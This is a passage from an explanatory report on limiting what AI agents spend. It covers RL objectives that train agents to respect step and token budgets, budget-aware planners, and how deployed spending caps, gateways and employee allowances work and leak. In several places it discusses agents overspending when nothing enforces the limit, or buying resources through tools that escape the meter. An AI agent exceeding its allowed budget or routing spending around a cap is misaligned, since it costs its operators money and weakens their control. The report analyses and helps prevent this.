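- tokens, counting everything the model writes, including its reasoning, but not the text it reads.

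The other environment was BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects that the agent sees only as text. The budget limited the number of turns, and one turn could contain several moves. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and resource, so no agent had to balance tokens against API calls.

The prompt gave the total budget at the start, and every later message gave the remaining amount, which is state augmentation in words. The prompt also included advice suited to the resource. Agents with a step budget were told to put several API calls into one block of code, and agents with a token budget had to announce before each step how many tokens they would use. If an agent overspent, the episode continued and the messages included the amount overspent.

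For each AppWorld resource, the training budgets were set at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of use by an agent trained only to complete tasks. For the 9B model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. An agent that ignored its budget would therefore stay within the tightest one in roughly 1 per cent of episodes and the loosest in roughly 90 per cent. The task-only agent's poor compliance is largely a result of how the budgets were chosen.

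Training used a variant of GRPO, the method behind LACONIC, with groups of eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. This variant does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of a penalty affects training even when every attempt succeeds. The 9B model went through 120 updates of eight groups each, or 7,680 episodes.

Lamb and colleagues then measured success within budget and natural compliance on new tasks. Success within budget is the share of episodes that complete the task without exceeding the budget. Natural compliance is the share that stay within the budget when nothing stops the agent from exceeding it. This includes failed episodes, so an agent that gives up immediately has perfect natural compliance even though it completes no tasks.

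### Eleven ways to score an episode

The agents differed mainly in how the training program scored an episode. Let $R$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $x = C/B$ be the episode's cost as a fraction of its budget, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The scores are:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Task-only | $R$ |
| Trunc | $R$, but the episode stops before any action that would overspend |
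| Gate | $R$ if $x \le 1$, otherwise $0$ |
| Gate-Neg | $R$ if $x \le 1$, otherwise $-1$ |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \min(1,\, x/2)$ |
| Sigmoid | $R - \sigma(2(x-1))$ |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2(x-1)^+)$ |
| Linear-Mag | $R - \tfrac12\min(1,\,(x-1)^+)$ |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2(x-1)^+}$ |
| Rate | $R$ if $x \le 1$, otherwise $R - \Lambda_B$ |
| Dual | the Linear-Mag score, minus $\Lambda_B$ if $x > 1$ |

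Trunc, Gate and Gate-Neg all treat the budget as a hard cutoff. Trunc makes overspending impossible during training, Gate gives no reward to episodes that overspend, and Gate-Neg penalises them. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalise resource use from the first action, so even a success that stays within budget loses some of its reward. Sigmoid-Gate, Linear-Mag and Exp-Mag leave episodes within budget alone and lower the score gradually as the overspend grows. Rate and Dual learn a separate penalty weight $\Lambda_B$ for each training budget. Gate-Neg follows the commercial training of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Linear-Cost follows that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

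Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 steps and completes its task in 12, so $x = 1.2$. Under four of the objectives, the score compares with other outcomes as follows:

| Objective | Success within 10 steps | Success in 12 steps | Failure within 10 steps | Failure in 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 | −0.60 to −0.10 |

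The range for Dual depends on the learned penalty weight, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Of the four, only Gate-Neg scores a late success below an on-time failure. Gate scores the two equally, and under Sigmoid-Gate a late success keeps most of its value.

### A separate price for each budget

Rate and Dual come from a chance constraint. Let $b$ stand for any one of the six training budgets. The agent should succeed as often as possible, subject to

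$$\mathbb{P}(C > b \mid \text{budget } b) \le 0.05 \quad \text{for every training budget } b.$$

The price for each budget changes after every batch that includes it. If $\hat p_b$ is the share of episodes that overspent at that budget, then

$$\Lambda_b \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\Lambda_b + \eta\,(\hat p_b - 0.05),\; 0,\; \Lambda_{\max}\big),$$

with $\eta = 0.06$ for the 9B model. This is the same mechanism as in LACONIC, except that the price responds to how often episodes overspend and not to their mean length. If 45 per cent of episodes overspend at a budget of 10 steps, that budget's price rises by 0.024.

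A single limit over all the budgets would be easier to run, but the agent could then exceed tight budgets and offset this by underspending on generous ones. An agent that always took 15 steps would stay well below 19.8, the mean of the six budgets, yet it would overspend every time a user allowed it 10 steps. A pooled limit on the rate of overspending has the same weakness. If an agent overspent in 30 per cent of episodes at the tightest budget and never at the other five, its pooled rate would be exactly 5 per cent, but a user who always chose the tightest budget would see overspending in 30 per cent of episodes.

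Separate constraints for each budget stop an agent from offsetting overspending at one budget with compliance at another, but it can still offset overspending on hard tasks with compliance on easy ones. If one task in twenty is hard, the agent can overspend on every hard task and still meet the 5 per cent limit. Someone who sends it only hard tasks would then see it exceed the budget every time.

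Training does not guarantee that agents stay within the limit, even on average. As in LACONIC, the penalty weight for overspending has a ceiling, so that a successful episode that overspends does not score below a failure within budget. The ceiling is 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual. Once a weight reaches its ceiling, the training program cannot raise it further, even if a fifth of the episodes at that budget still overspend.

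Dual adds a second penalty that grows with the size of the overspend, because the learned penalty for overspending sometimes has no effect. If all eight attempts at a task overspend, the learned penalty lowers their scores equally, and subtracting the group's mean score cancels it. If all eight also fail, Rate gives them identical scores and the model learns nothing from them. Under Dual, an attempt that took 12 steps on a budget of 10 still scores 0.3 more than one that took 18. Groups in which every attempt fails and overspends are likely early in training, when budgets are tight and the model is weak.

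### What the trained agents did

The untrained models performed poorly even though they saw the same budget messages. With a budget of 36 steps, the 9B model completed 37 per cent of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the 4B model completed 19 per cent. The budget probably explains little of the 9B model's failure, because the software ended every 9B episode at 40 steps anyway. With token budgets, the 9B model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its episodes.

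Training only on the task raised the agent's success rate, but its compliance with budgets remained weak. Its resource use varied with task difficulty and hardly at all with the stated budget. The better budget-trained agents improved in both success and compliance. They used more steps and tokens when the budget allowed, and used most of the extra on hard tasks. When the budget limited API calls, however, usage depended mainly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget.

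Agents with step budgets saved steps largely by putting more API calls into each block of code. The task-only 9B agent made about one call per step. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. At 1.9 calls per step, a task that needs 18 calls takes about 10 steps instead of 18. It still uses 18 calls, so an organisation that pays by the call would save nothing from a step budget. In BabyAI, an agent allowed seven turns planned its route, sent seven moves in a single turn, and finished in four turns.

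These habits carried over to new conditions. On AppWorld, the better agents handled budgets they had not trained on. With step budgets, they kept their advantage on harder tasks involving unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training. However, ASTRA used the same Python interface as AppWorld, so it tested transfer to new tasks more than to a new way of working.

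To compare the objectives, Lamb and colleagues took the best success rate that any of them achieved at each budget and measured how far the others fell short. These averages cover both model sizes and all four kinds of budget:

| Objective | Mean gap to the best, percentage points | Share of budgets within 2 points of the best | Share of budgets where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8 per cent | 10.8 per cent |
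| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8 per cent | 12.4 per cent |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3 per cent | 11.6 per cent |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0 per cent | 16.1 per cent |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0 per cent | 3.1 per cent |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
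| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5 per cent | 3.1 per cent |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the order of the top objectives means little. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the objectives with new random seeds, success rates changed by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by about ten for Linear-Mag, far more than the 0.4 points separating Dual and Gate. The gap of about ten points between Linear-Mag and most of the others is harder to attribute to chance, and Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag at tight and moderate budgets in the repeated runs.

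Linear-Mag's weakness is understandable, since it deducts only 0.1 for a success at 120 per cent of budget. Rate's poor result is more puzzling, because Gate shares a flaw with Rate and still did nearly as well as Dual, which was designed to fix that flaw. When every attempt overspends, Rate provides no training signal about compliance, and neither does Gate, which gives all eight attempts a zero.

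### Why the most successful agents are not the most compliant

Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance on both AppWorld and ASTRA, but its success within budget was on average 2.7 points further from the best than Gate's. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's heavy penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit.

Take an agent with a token budget that is nearly spent. It can give up now, which scores 0 under all four objectives in the example, or make one more attempt of unknown length. With probability $p$ the attempt succeeds within the budget. Otherwise the agent fails and ends up 20 per cent over. Under Gate-Neg, the attempt has an expected score of

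$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so it is worth making only if $p$ is above 50 per cent. Under Sigmoid-Gate the threshold is about 16 per cent, and under Dual it is between 9 and 38 per cent, depending on the price. Under Gate any chance at all is worth taking, because an overspend costs nothing beyond the lost reward.

If $p$ is 40 per cent in a hundred such episodes, the best policy under Gate attempts every task, completing 40 and overspending on 60. The best policy under Gate-Neg gives up every time, with no successes and no overspends. The choice is easier for an agent that can predict exactly what its next action will use. With a step budget, for instance, it can work until one step remains and use that step to end the task.

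The better choice therefore depends on whether something outside the agent enforces the budget. If a gateway cuts every episode off at its budget, the 60 failed attempts use only what was left of the budget, and Gate's extra successes require little extra resource use. If nothing enforces the limit, Gate-Neg is the safer choice. Neither guarantees that the agent will stay within budget, since no objective achieved perfect compliance across all budgets and settings.

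When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg overspent, they generally went over by comparatively little, even though both objectives treat an overrun of 1 per cent and one of 100 per cent alike. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found the same flaw in Sauté's flat penalty. The way GRPO assigns credit may explain the small overruns. When one of the eight attempts succeeds within budget, training makes everything written in an overspending attempt less likely, including the text that came after the limit.

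That finding concerns the average overrun, not the largest. In these tests, the software limited the largest overrun by ending the 9B model's AppWorld episodes after 40 turns, so an agent with a budget of 10 steps could use at most four times its budget.

### Cutting episodes off during training

Trunc and Gate both reward success within the budget, and differ only in whether the episode continues past the limit. Trunc did worse, even though its training matches a deployment with a hard limit. Its mean gap to the best was 7.56 points, compared with 3.33 for Gate, and it was close to the best at about half as many budgets.

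Gate keeps the text an agent writes after overspending in the training data, where the program can discourage it. Trunc deletes that text before the model can learn from it. Every Trunc episode complies during training because the software enforces the budget, so this compliance is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself. However, Trunc takes less compute to train, since no episode runs past its budget.

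Tight limits also cause a problem for both Trunc and Gate. If the model almost never finishes in time, nearly every attempt scores zero and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) quantifies this problem in an artificial task. An agent makes $H$ choices between left and right, and only one of the $2^H$ possible paths stays within budget. An agent that chooses at random needs $2^H$ attempts, on average, to find it.

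Their remedy is to start with a loose budget and tighten it as the agent improves, so that a fair share of attempts always earns a reward. They prove that the number of attempts needed then grows only as $H^3$. For 20 choices and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 12,000 attempts. Under the strict budget, the first success takes about a million attempts on average.

The advantage is smaller on real problems, but it is there. Tzannetos and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic word problems within a strict token limit, and lowered the training limit for each problem as long as about half of the attempts succeeded:

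| Method | Mean tokens | Accuracy | Accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 138 | 77 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Instruction to give only the answer | 104 | 60 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Strict limit from the start | 5 | 61 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Limit tightened gradually | 3 | 74 per cent | 74 per cent |

Drawing a random limit for each episode worked for Lamb and colleagues but not for Tzannetos and colleagues. The likely reason is that the prompts in the Tzannetos experiments did not mention the limit, so the model could not tell a strict episode from a lenient one. Tzannetos and colleagues' method produces a model for one fixed set of limits.

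In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tighten the search budget during training and state it in the prompt. Their method, AnySearch, trains a model to answer questions using up to five searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Over the first 100 training steps, the budget falls from five searches to one, and each turn begins with the number remaining. For the next 400 steps, the prompt gives only the total, and the program chooses budgets at random, favouring those at which the model is weakest. A correct answer earns a bonus for unused searches, and the bonus is larger on questions that the model usually gets right.

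With five searches, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way answered an average of 43.1 per cent of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 40.3 per cent for the best competing method. On one of those sets, its accuracy rose further, from about 40 to 42 per cent, when it was allowed eight searches, more than it ever had in training. The bonus rarely made the model stop too early. Out of about 12,000 questions, there were only 41 that a smaller model got wrong with searches left over and a version trained without the bonus got right.

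Sun and colleagues found that the trained model gained nothing from seeing its remaining budget. This may not hold for other resources, because a model can count five searches by looking back through the conversation but can hardly count 3,000 tokens. AnySearch also provides no evidence on whether the model would stay within its budget without enforcement, because the software blocks further searches once the budget is used up.

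### Planning within a hard limit

Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. The agent's skill then affects how much it achieves before the cutoff, and software can supply some of that skill while the agent runs, without training it. This approach also suits tools whose prices change after training.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* describes one such method, budget-aware value tree search, for agents with hard limits on both tool calls and tokens. The program keeps several partial lines of work open, and the model gives each one a value $V$ according to how much progress its latest step made. The program then picks one to continue with probability proportional to

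$$V^{1/r},$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains, taking whichever of the two budgets is closer to running out. Suppose two lines of work have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the program continues the better one two times in three. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4, and it does so 94 per cent of the time. On four sets of multi-step questions, this search under a tight budget outperformed independent parallel attempts with four times the resources.

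The planner in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, called INTENT, looks ahead instead. Before the agent makes a paid call, a second model imitates the tools and plays out the rest of the agent's plan as if every call succeeded. For each call $k$ in that plan, it also predicts the probability $\rho_k$ that the call gives the agent what it wants. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs $1/\rho_k$ attempts on average, so a call with price $c_k$ has an expected cost of $c_k/\rho_k$. The planner allows the next call if the agent can pay for it and if

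$$\gamma \sum_{k} \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le \text{remaining budget},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose 45 units remain, and the plan is a database call at 12 units with a 60 per cent chance of success, followed by a market-data call at 20 units with an 80 per cent chance. The expected costs are 20 and 25, so with $\gamma = 1$ the plan just fits. If it did not, the planner would block the call and show the agent the forecast, so that it could choose another.

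The forecast is an average, so a run of failed calls can exceed it. INTENT guarantees the limit with a much simpler check that the remaining budget covers the next call, which works because every tool has a fixed, known price. In the StableToolBench test, INTENT kept every task within 50 units and solved 63.8 per cent of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 76.0 per cent with GPT-5 nano. A plainer search, which abandons any branch that would exceed the budget, also stayed within the limit on every task, but its solve rate was about 19 percentage points lower with each model.

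INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the same models with only prices and running costs in their prompts. The 50-unit budget covered only tool fees, so the extra tokens didn't count against it.

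## Caps in deployed software and company allowances

Unlike the tools in the INTENT tests, a model call has no fixed price, and a fleet makes many calls at once. Companies that sell hard limits therefore have to choose when to count a cost and which costs to count, and either choice can let spending exceed the limit.

These choices differ across three products. *Budget* documents the limits in Docker's software for running agents. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap on one cloud service. TokenOps, which Microsoft released as open source, wraps an agent's calls to models and tools.

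| | Docker | Google Cloud | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Price of model responses, tokens, agents' working time | Estimated cost of one service at list price | Price of every model call |
| Scope and period | One session, with all its agents | One service in one project, for a calendar month | One run, across programs and agents |
| When the check happens | Between turns | As cost estimates arrive, some minutes late | Before each call |
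| At the limit | The session stops until someone edits the settings | New requests fail until next month, or until someone lifts the cap | All further calls fail until an operator resumes the run |
| What escapes | The turn in progress, models without a known price, spending before a restart | Requests in progress, running machines and storage, other services | Calls outside the wrapper and, by default, some simultaneous calls |

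### How the three limits behave

In Docker's software, all the agents in a session share one budget, so starting more agents does not raise the session's limit. An operator who wants separate limits can give each agent its own named budget. If nobody sets a budget, the session has no limit.

The budget covers a whole session, which can include many requests from a user. The software compares spending with the budget only between turns. A session that has spent $4.99 of a $5 budget can therefore start another turn, and if that turn costs $3, the total reaches $7.99. Similarly, a ten-minute time limit doesn't interrupt a tool that has already started, even if the tool takes an hour. Docker advises operators to leave some headroom.

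The program that runs the agents keeps the running totals only in memory. When it restarts, a resumed conversation keeps its history but gets a full budget again, so a session restarted three times could spend 20 dollars on a 5-dollar budget. The money limit also doesn't apply to models for which the software has no price, although it displays a warning.

Google Cloud's cap covers a month of one project's spending on one of four services, such as the Gemini API, which is a much larger unit than an episode. If one faulty agent uses up the month's budget on the 3rd, the cap also stops every other agent in the project that relies on that service. Google Cloud enforces most caps using cost estimates that leave out discounts, so that it can act sooner. A customer with a 20 per cent discount would therefore reach a cap of 1,000 dollars with a real bill of about 800 dollars.

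An administrator can lift the cap to get the other agents working again, but it then stays off for the rest of the month unless the administrator also raises the amount. If nobody intervenes, the block ends on the first day of the next month, when the count returns to zero. A faulty agent that has kept retrying its refused calls could then start spending again.

Microsoft sets a budget for each run, which is an episode together with any agents it starts. Every call carries the run's identifier, so calls from different programs count against the same budget. Ten fixed rules determine what happens to each call, without using a language model. The rules are meant to redirect an agent before stopping it, because halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the operator wanted to avoid.

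At about 80 per cent of the budget, one rule switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with what it has. Another rule calculates the maximum cost of the next call. If that is more than the remaining budget, the wrapper lowers the limit on answer length or stops the run. For example, with 2 cents left after paying for the input, the agent could still write 2,000 tokens at 10 dollars per million output tokens. Other rules check for repeated actions, malformed tool calls, oversized tool results and too many simultaneous calls.

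Google Cloud's cap applies to a whole project, so a single run can use all of it. This is a better objection to the cap than Microsoft's argument that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway agent because the total becomes known only after the money is spent. Microsoft's argument is too strong for Google Cloud's cap, since Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services take effect within minutes.

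Some gateways can group requests by run if the agent labels its calls, although Microsoft also argues that gateways receive only separate requests and cannot link them to a run. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the documentation of a widely used gateway program, describes a dollar limit for each agent session, which works only if every call includes a session identifier. LiteLLM can also limit the number of calls in a session, but according to its *Agent Iteration Budgets*, that counter expires after an hour by default. If the hour runs from the first call, a limit of 25 calls per session would let an agent that never stops make 600 calls a day.

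### Fifty agents and one dollar

Suppose a fleet has spent 99 of its 100 dollars. Fifty agents check the balance at the same moment, and each sees a dollar left and starts a call that costs 2 dollars, which brings the total to 199 dollars. The "hard" mode in the software library liter-llm has this weakness because it records the cost of a call after the response. Its developers describe the mode as best-effort when many requests run at once.

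The overrun does have a bound. If at most $n$ calls can be in progress together and none costs more than $m$, this kind of check keeps the total below

$$B + n\,m.$$

For one agent that makes one call at a time, the overrun is less than the price of a call. For 50 agents making 2-dollar calls at the same time, it can be almost 100 dollars, about as large as the budget.

Checking whether the next call would fit under the cap is not enough either. If a fleet of 50 agents had spent 98 dollars of a 100-dollar cap and all of them checked at once, each would find enough left for its own 2-dollar call, and the total would reach 198 dollars.

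Reservation closes this gap by setting aside the greatest possible cost of a call before the call may start. Let $S$ be the spending recorded so far and $R$ the amount already set aside for calls in progress. The gateway admits a new call only if

$$S + R + m \le B.$$

With 99 dollars spent, the sum is $99 + 0 + 2 = 101$, which exceeds the 100-dollar budget, so the gateway refuses all 50 calls and the last dollar stays unspent. With 98 dollars spent, it admits one call, which raises $R$ to 2, and refuses the other 49. When the call finishes, the gateway replaces the reserved 2 dollars with the actual cost and frees the difference. LiteLLM reserves money this way by default, and warns that simultaneous requests can exceed the budget if an operator switches reservation off.

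The gateway must check the sum and record the new reservation in a single step that no other call can interrupt, and all the agents must use the same record. In Microsoft's first version of TokenOps, a research agent and a summarising agent worked on one run in separate programs, and each program kept its own count. A limit of 2 dollars for the run therefore let each agent spend 2 dollars, even though every local check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a shared ledger.

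The fix is complete when the agents work one at a time, as they did in that test. When they work at the same time, it depends on a TokenOps setting. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after each call, so several programs could briefly treat the same money as unspent. Under a stricter setting, it reads the shared ledger before every call, so each call has to wait for the reply.

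*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) turns the condition into a rule about what a supplier may promise. It is a single-author draft with no formal standing as an internet standard. Under its rules, if several programs can spend the same budget without sharing one record, the supplier may claim only a limit for each program, not for the total. They also require an agent that passes part of its budget to another agent to give that part up, so an agent with 100 dollars that delegates 30 keeps 70.

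Reservation holds back money that most calls never use. Suppose 10 dollars remain and output costs 10 dollars per million tokens. If a request sets no maximum length and the model can write 128,000 tokens, the gateway must set aside 1.28 dollars for the answer. It can then run only seven such calls at a time, even if a typical answer costs 1 cent. If each request limits the answer to 2,000 tokens, the reservation falls to 2 cents and 500 calls can run together, but any answer that needs more than 2,000 tokens ends early.

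LiteLLM has separate limits on tokens per minute, for which it suggests that operators estimate an answer's length at about the 95th percentile of past answers. Reserving that many tokens instead of the maximum admits more traffic, but about one answer in twenty will be longer than its reservation. This may be acceptable for a rate limit but would not enforce a hard budget.

If a program crashes after sending a request, it may be unclear whether the supplier did the work. Schrock's draft charges the budget in that case, because returning the money could let the agent spend it twice. Reservations that nobody clears can cause the opposite problem, blocking requests even though there is money in the budget. LiteLLM acknowledges this and suggests turning reservation off as a temporary fix.

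Reservation also fails when the gateway cannot estimate the maximum cost. A batch request names a file of prompts, so LiteLLM cannot price the work in advance and records the cost when the batch finishes. It also cannot reserve money for some image and audio requests, because they have no token price.

The LiteLLM gateway keeps its running spending totals in an in-memory store. If that store restarts from an old copy, an account's recorded total may be lower than its actual spending. Operators can make the gateway check the main database as well. With this check on, the gateway refuses a request if neither source can confirm the total, so a database fault stops the agents. Without any database, LiteLLM doesn't enforce its overall budget and only logs one warning when the gateway starts.

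### Spending outside the meter

As in the DN42 case, a count of model calls does not include what the agent buys through its tools. Under Docker's money limit, an agent could rent a server for 500 dollars a day while the session showed a few cents of spending. Google Cloud's cap similarly does not pause machines or storage that are already running. A limit on such purchases has to apply where the agent makes them, for instance through an account without permission to rent large machines.

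A single request to ordinary office software can lead to charges from several companies. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* gives an example from Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti. A user asks Microsoft's assistant Copilot for last night's sales. Copilot gets the figures from Salesforce, notices a problem and opens a ticket in ServiceNow, and all three companies charge by use. A cap set with one company does not limit the bills from the other two.

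Several suppliers introduced caps on their own services in the summer of 2026. Baker (2026), writing for the software-management company Torii in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five between 18 June and 26 August. Anthropic's and Amazon's caps apply to a session or a single run, while OpenAI's and Google's apply to a month. Baker also notes that OpenAI removed the hard caps on its API earlier in the year and brought them back in July. An organisation that relies on a supplier's cap should therefore check from time to time that it still exists.

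Monitoring also adds to the cost. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that monitor other agents than on the original application.

### Late meters and token buckets

A cap can also rely on outdated spending figures. According to Google's *Billing*, which covers the Gemini API, the spending figures used to enforce project caps can be delayed by around ten minutes. A fleet that spends 30 dollars a minute can therefore spend another 300 dollars after it reaches the cap. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says customers are responsible for that excess. Agent sessions and batch jobs can also exceed the cap because they run for a long time.

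Prepaid accounts have the same problem. Google warns that even an account with no automatic top-up can go below zero before the service stops, and it deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase. Customers who use automatic top-ups can set a monthly maximum for them. The chief executive of Maxio apparently had no such maximum when he spent 1,000 dollars in a weekend.

Google Cloud recommends setting a cap slightly below the real limit. The gap should equal the highest possible rate of spending multiplied by the meter's delay. If an organisation must not exceed 1,000 dollars, its fleet spends at most 30 dollars a minute, and its meter runs ten minutes behind, it should set the cap at 700 dollars. This margin is reliable only if something else limits the rate of spending, because a fault could raise the rate to 300 dollars a minute, and the fleet would then spend 3,000 dollars before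 the meter caught up.

Networks and APIs commonly limit rates with a token bucket. Its tokens are permits to send something, not language-model tokens, and are called permits here. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, defines the bucket by its capacity $b$ and the rate $r$ at which permits arrive. Each call uses one permit, and a call made when the bucket is empty breaks the limit. Permits that arrive when the bucket is full are lost.

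At the start of any period, the bucket holds at most $b$ permits, and during a period of length $t$ at most $rt$ more arrive. The number of calls in that period is therefore at most

$$b + r\,t.$$

IEEE 802, the committee behind many network standards, has published slides that give the same bound for bytes of traffic. The slides combine it with a separate limit on the peak rate, so a sender cannot release the whole burst at once.

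Suppose one agent has a bucket that holds 20 permits and gains 2 per minute. If the agent calls as often as it can, it makes 20 calls at once and then one every 30 seconds:

| Length of the episode | Most calls allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 |
| 1 hour | 140 |
| 1 day | 2,900 |
| 30 days | 86,420 |

The bucket prevents sudden bursts, but it doesn't limit the total number of calls in an episode that can run forever. If the software also ends each episode after 30 minutes, an episode can use at most $20 + 2 \times 30 = 80$ calls, so the two limits together act as a per-episode budget.

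The bucket limits how much a fleet can spend before the charges appear on the meter. Suppose all the agents share a bucket of 50 permits that gains 10 per minute, each call costs at most 1 dollar, and every charge appears within ten minutes of the call. The meter can then be missing at most $50 + 10 \times 10 = 150$ dollars of spending, so a cap of 850 dollars keeps the total within 1,000, even if the agents malfunction.

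Budgets that reset at fixed times limit bursts less well than token buckets do. LiteLLM can limit a key to 10 dollars a day, but the budget resets at midnight UTC, so an agent could spend 10 dollars just before midnight and another 10 just after. A bucket that held 10 dollars and refilled at 10 dollars a day would allow little more than 10 dollars in the same few minutes. LiteLLM also lets operators combine periods, for example 10 dollars a day and 100 a month, so that one bad day cannot use up the month's budget.

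A rate limit can also fail to stop a loop when software switches models automatically. If an operator has named a substitute model, LiteLLM by default sends requests that exceed a model's rate limit to the substitute, where that limit does not apply. The loop then continues on the substitute unless the operator changes the setting.

### Allowances for employees

Many companies now limit what each employee may spend on AI, regardless of how many agents the employee runs. This allowance falls between a per-episode budget and a budget for the whole fleet. One episode can use up an employee's entire allowance, but the company can spend at most the allowance times the number of employees.

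Apple's allowance for AI use is among the largest reported. Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that the company cut the daily cap for some engineers from 300 dollars to 200 in October 2026 and was considering 100. Many groups outside engineering had a cap of 100 dollars a day, which could fall to 25 for some. The figures come from unnamed people with knowledge of the change, and Apple declined to comment. An engineer who used the full 200 dollars on 21 working days would spend 4,200 dollars a month.

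Uber caps each employee's spending at 1,500 dollars a month per AI coding tool, a company spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg. Spending on one tool does not count towards the limit on another (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*), so an engineer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend 3,000 dollars a month. If all 4,200 engineers who used Claude Code in March reached the cap, that tool would cost Uber 6.3 million dollars a month.

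Advertising agencies have tried several arrangements, which Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes. They differ mostly in what happens when an employee reaches the limit:

| Company | Allowance | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 200 dollars a day for some engineers | Employees can ask senior leaders for an exemption |
| Uber | 1,500 dollars a month per coding tool | Employees can ask permission to exceed it |
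| PMG | 50 dollars a day | Repeated cases lead to a larger budget or advice on other models |
| Roast | A fixed number of tokens per person | The agency can raise the cap at busy times |
| Brainlabs | A spending tier for each person | The department head reviews the work and can approve the next tier |

Another agency, Dept, caps teams instead of individuals, so heavy users can use what light users on their team don't. Domino Data Lab, a software company, gives each employee a monthly number of tokens based on how much value it expects AI to add to that person's work. It told IT Brew that employees can approve their own increases, so the budget is a soft limit, although the extra step may still make people think before they use more.

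Daily and monthly allowances fail in different ways. A daily cap of 200 dollars limits a runaway agent to 200 dollars a day, whereas a monthly cap of 1,500 dollars lets it spend the full amount in one night. But a daily cap can also block legitimate work when spending is uneven. An engineer who needs 50 dollars on each of four days and 600 on the fifth averages only 160 dollars a day, yet still hits the 200-dollar cap on the fifth day. Dept's team cap and Apple's exemptions both partly ease this problem.

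John Campbell, who heads AI at Roast, told Digiday that the cap makes people think about what they use tokens for. Some had stopped giving AI repetitive work that ordinary software does better. When employees at PMG reach the cap, the agency talks with them, which can reveal a poor choice of model or a real need for more money. Digiday adds that today's prices depend on heavy investment by AI companies and may rise, so agencies would benefit from learning to control their spending now.

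The expected rise in prices is also an argument against caps. If AI will never be cheaper than it is now, companies should use it heavily while they work out what it is good for, and a cap discourages those experiments. However, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card provider Ramp, told IT Brew that competition is making the most advanced models much cheaper. If he is right, a fixed dollar allowance will buy more AI use over time.

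A cap also doesn't improve the choice of model, which Jonathan Whiteside of Dept considers a big factor in keeping costs down. Allowances in tokens can even encourage the wrong choice, because they count all tokens equally, although a token from an advanced model costs more than one from a simple model. But Syphard points out that a cheap model can use many more tokens if it has to repeat a task until it succeeds.

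Some companies rely on advice alone. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that Accenture told staff to stop using AI for tasks such as turning PDFs into slides, and that Amazon reminded its engineers that not every task needs AI. Such advice may lower average spending, but it would not stop an agent stuck in a loop overnight.

It is unclear how much money the caps save. Some Apple employees told Gurman that few colleagues had used the full 300 dollars. If they are right, a cap of 200 dollars changes little for most people. A cap would hardly matter at many companies, since the median Ramp client spends 11 dollars per employee a month, according to figures in Mint.

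Uber's total AI spending stopped growing in April, but the company changed several things besides the cap. Axios lists cheaper models for small tasks, a display of each session's running cost, and a prompt cache that lasts an hour instead of five minutes. Uber also limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. If that limit applies to the context, it reduces the maximum input per call by 60 per cent but doesn't limit the number of calls.

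### How many companies can stop a runaway

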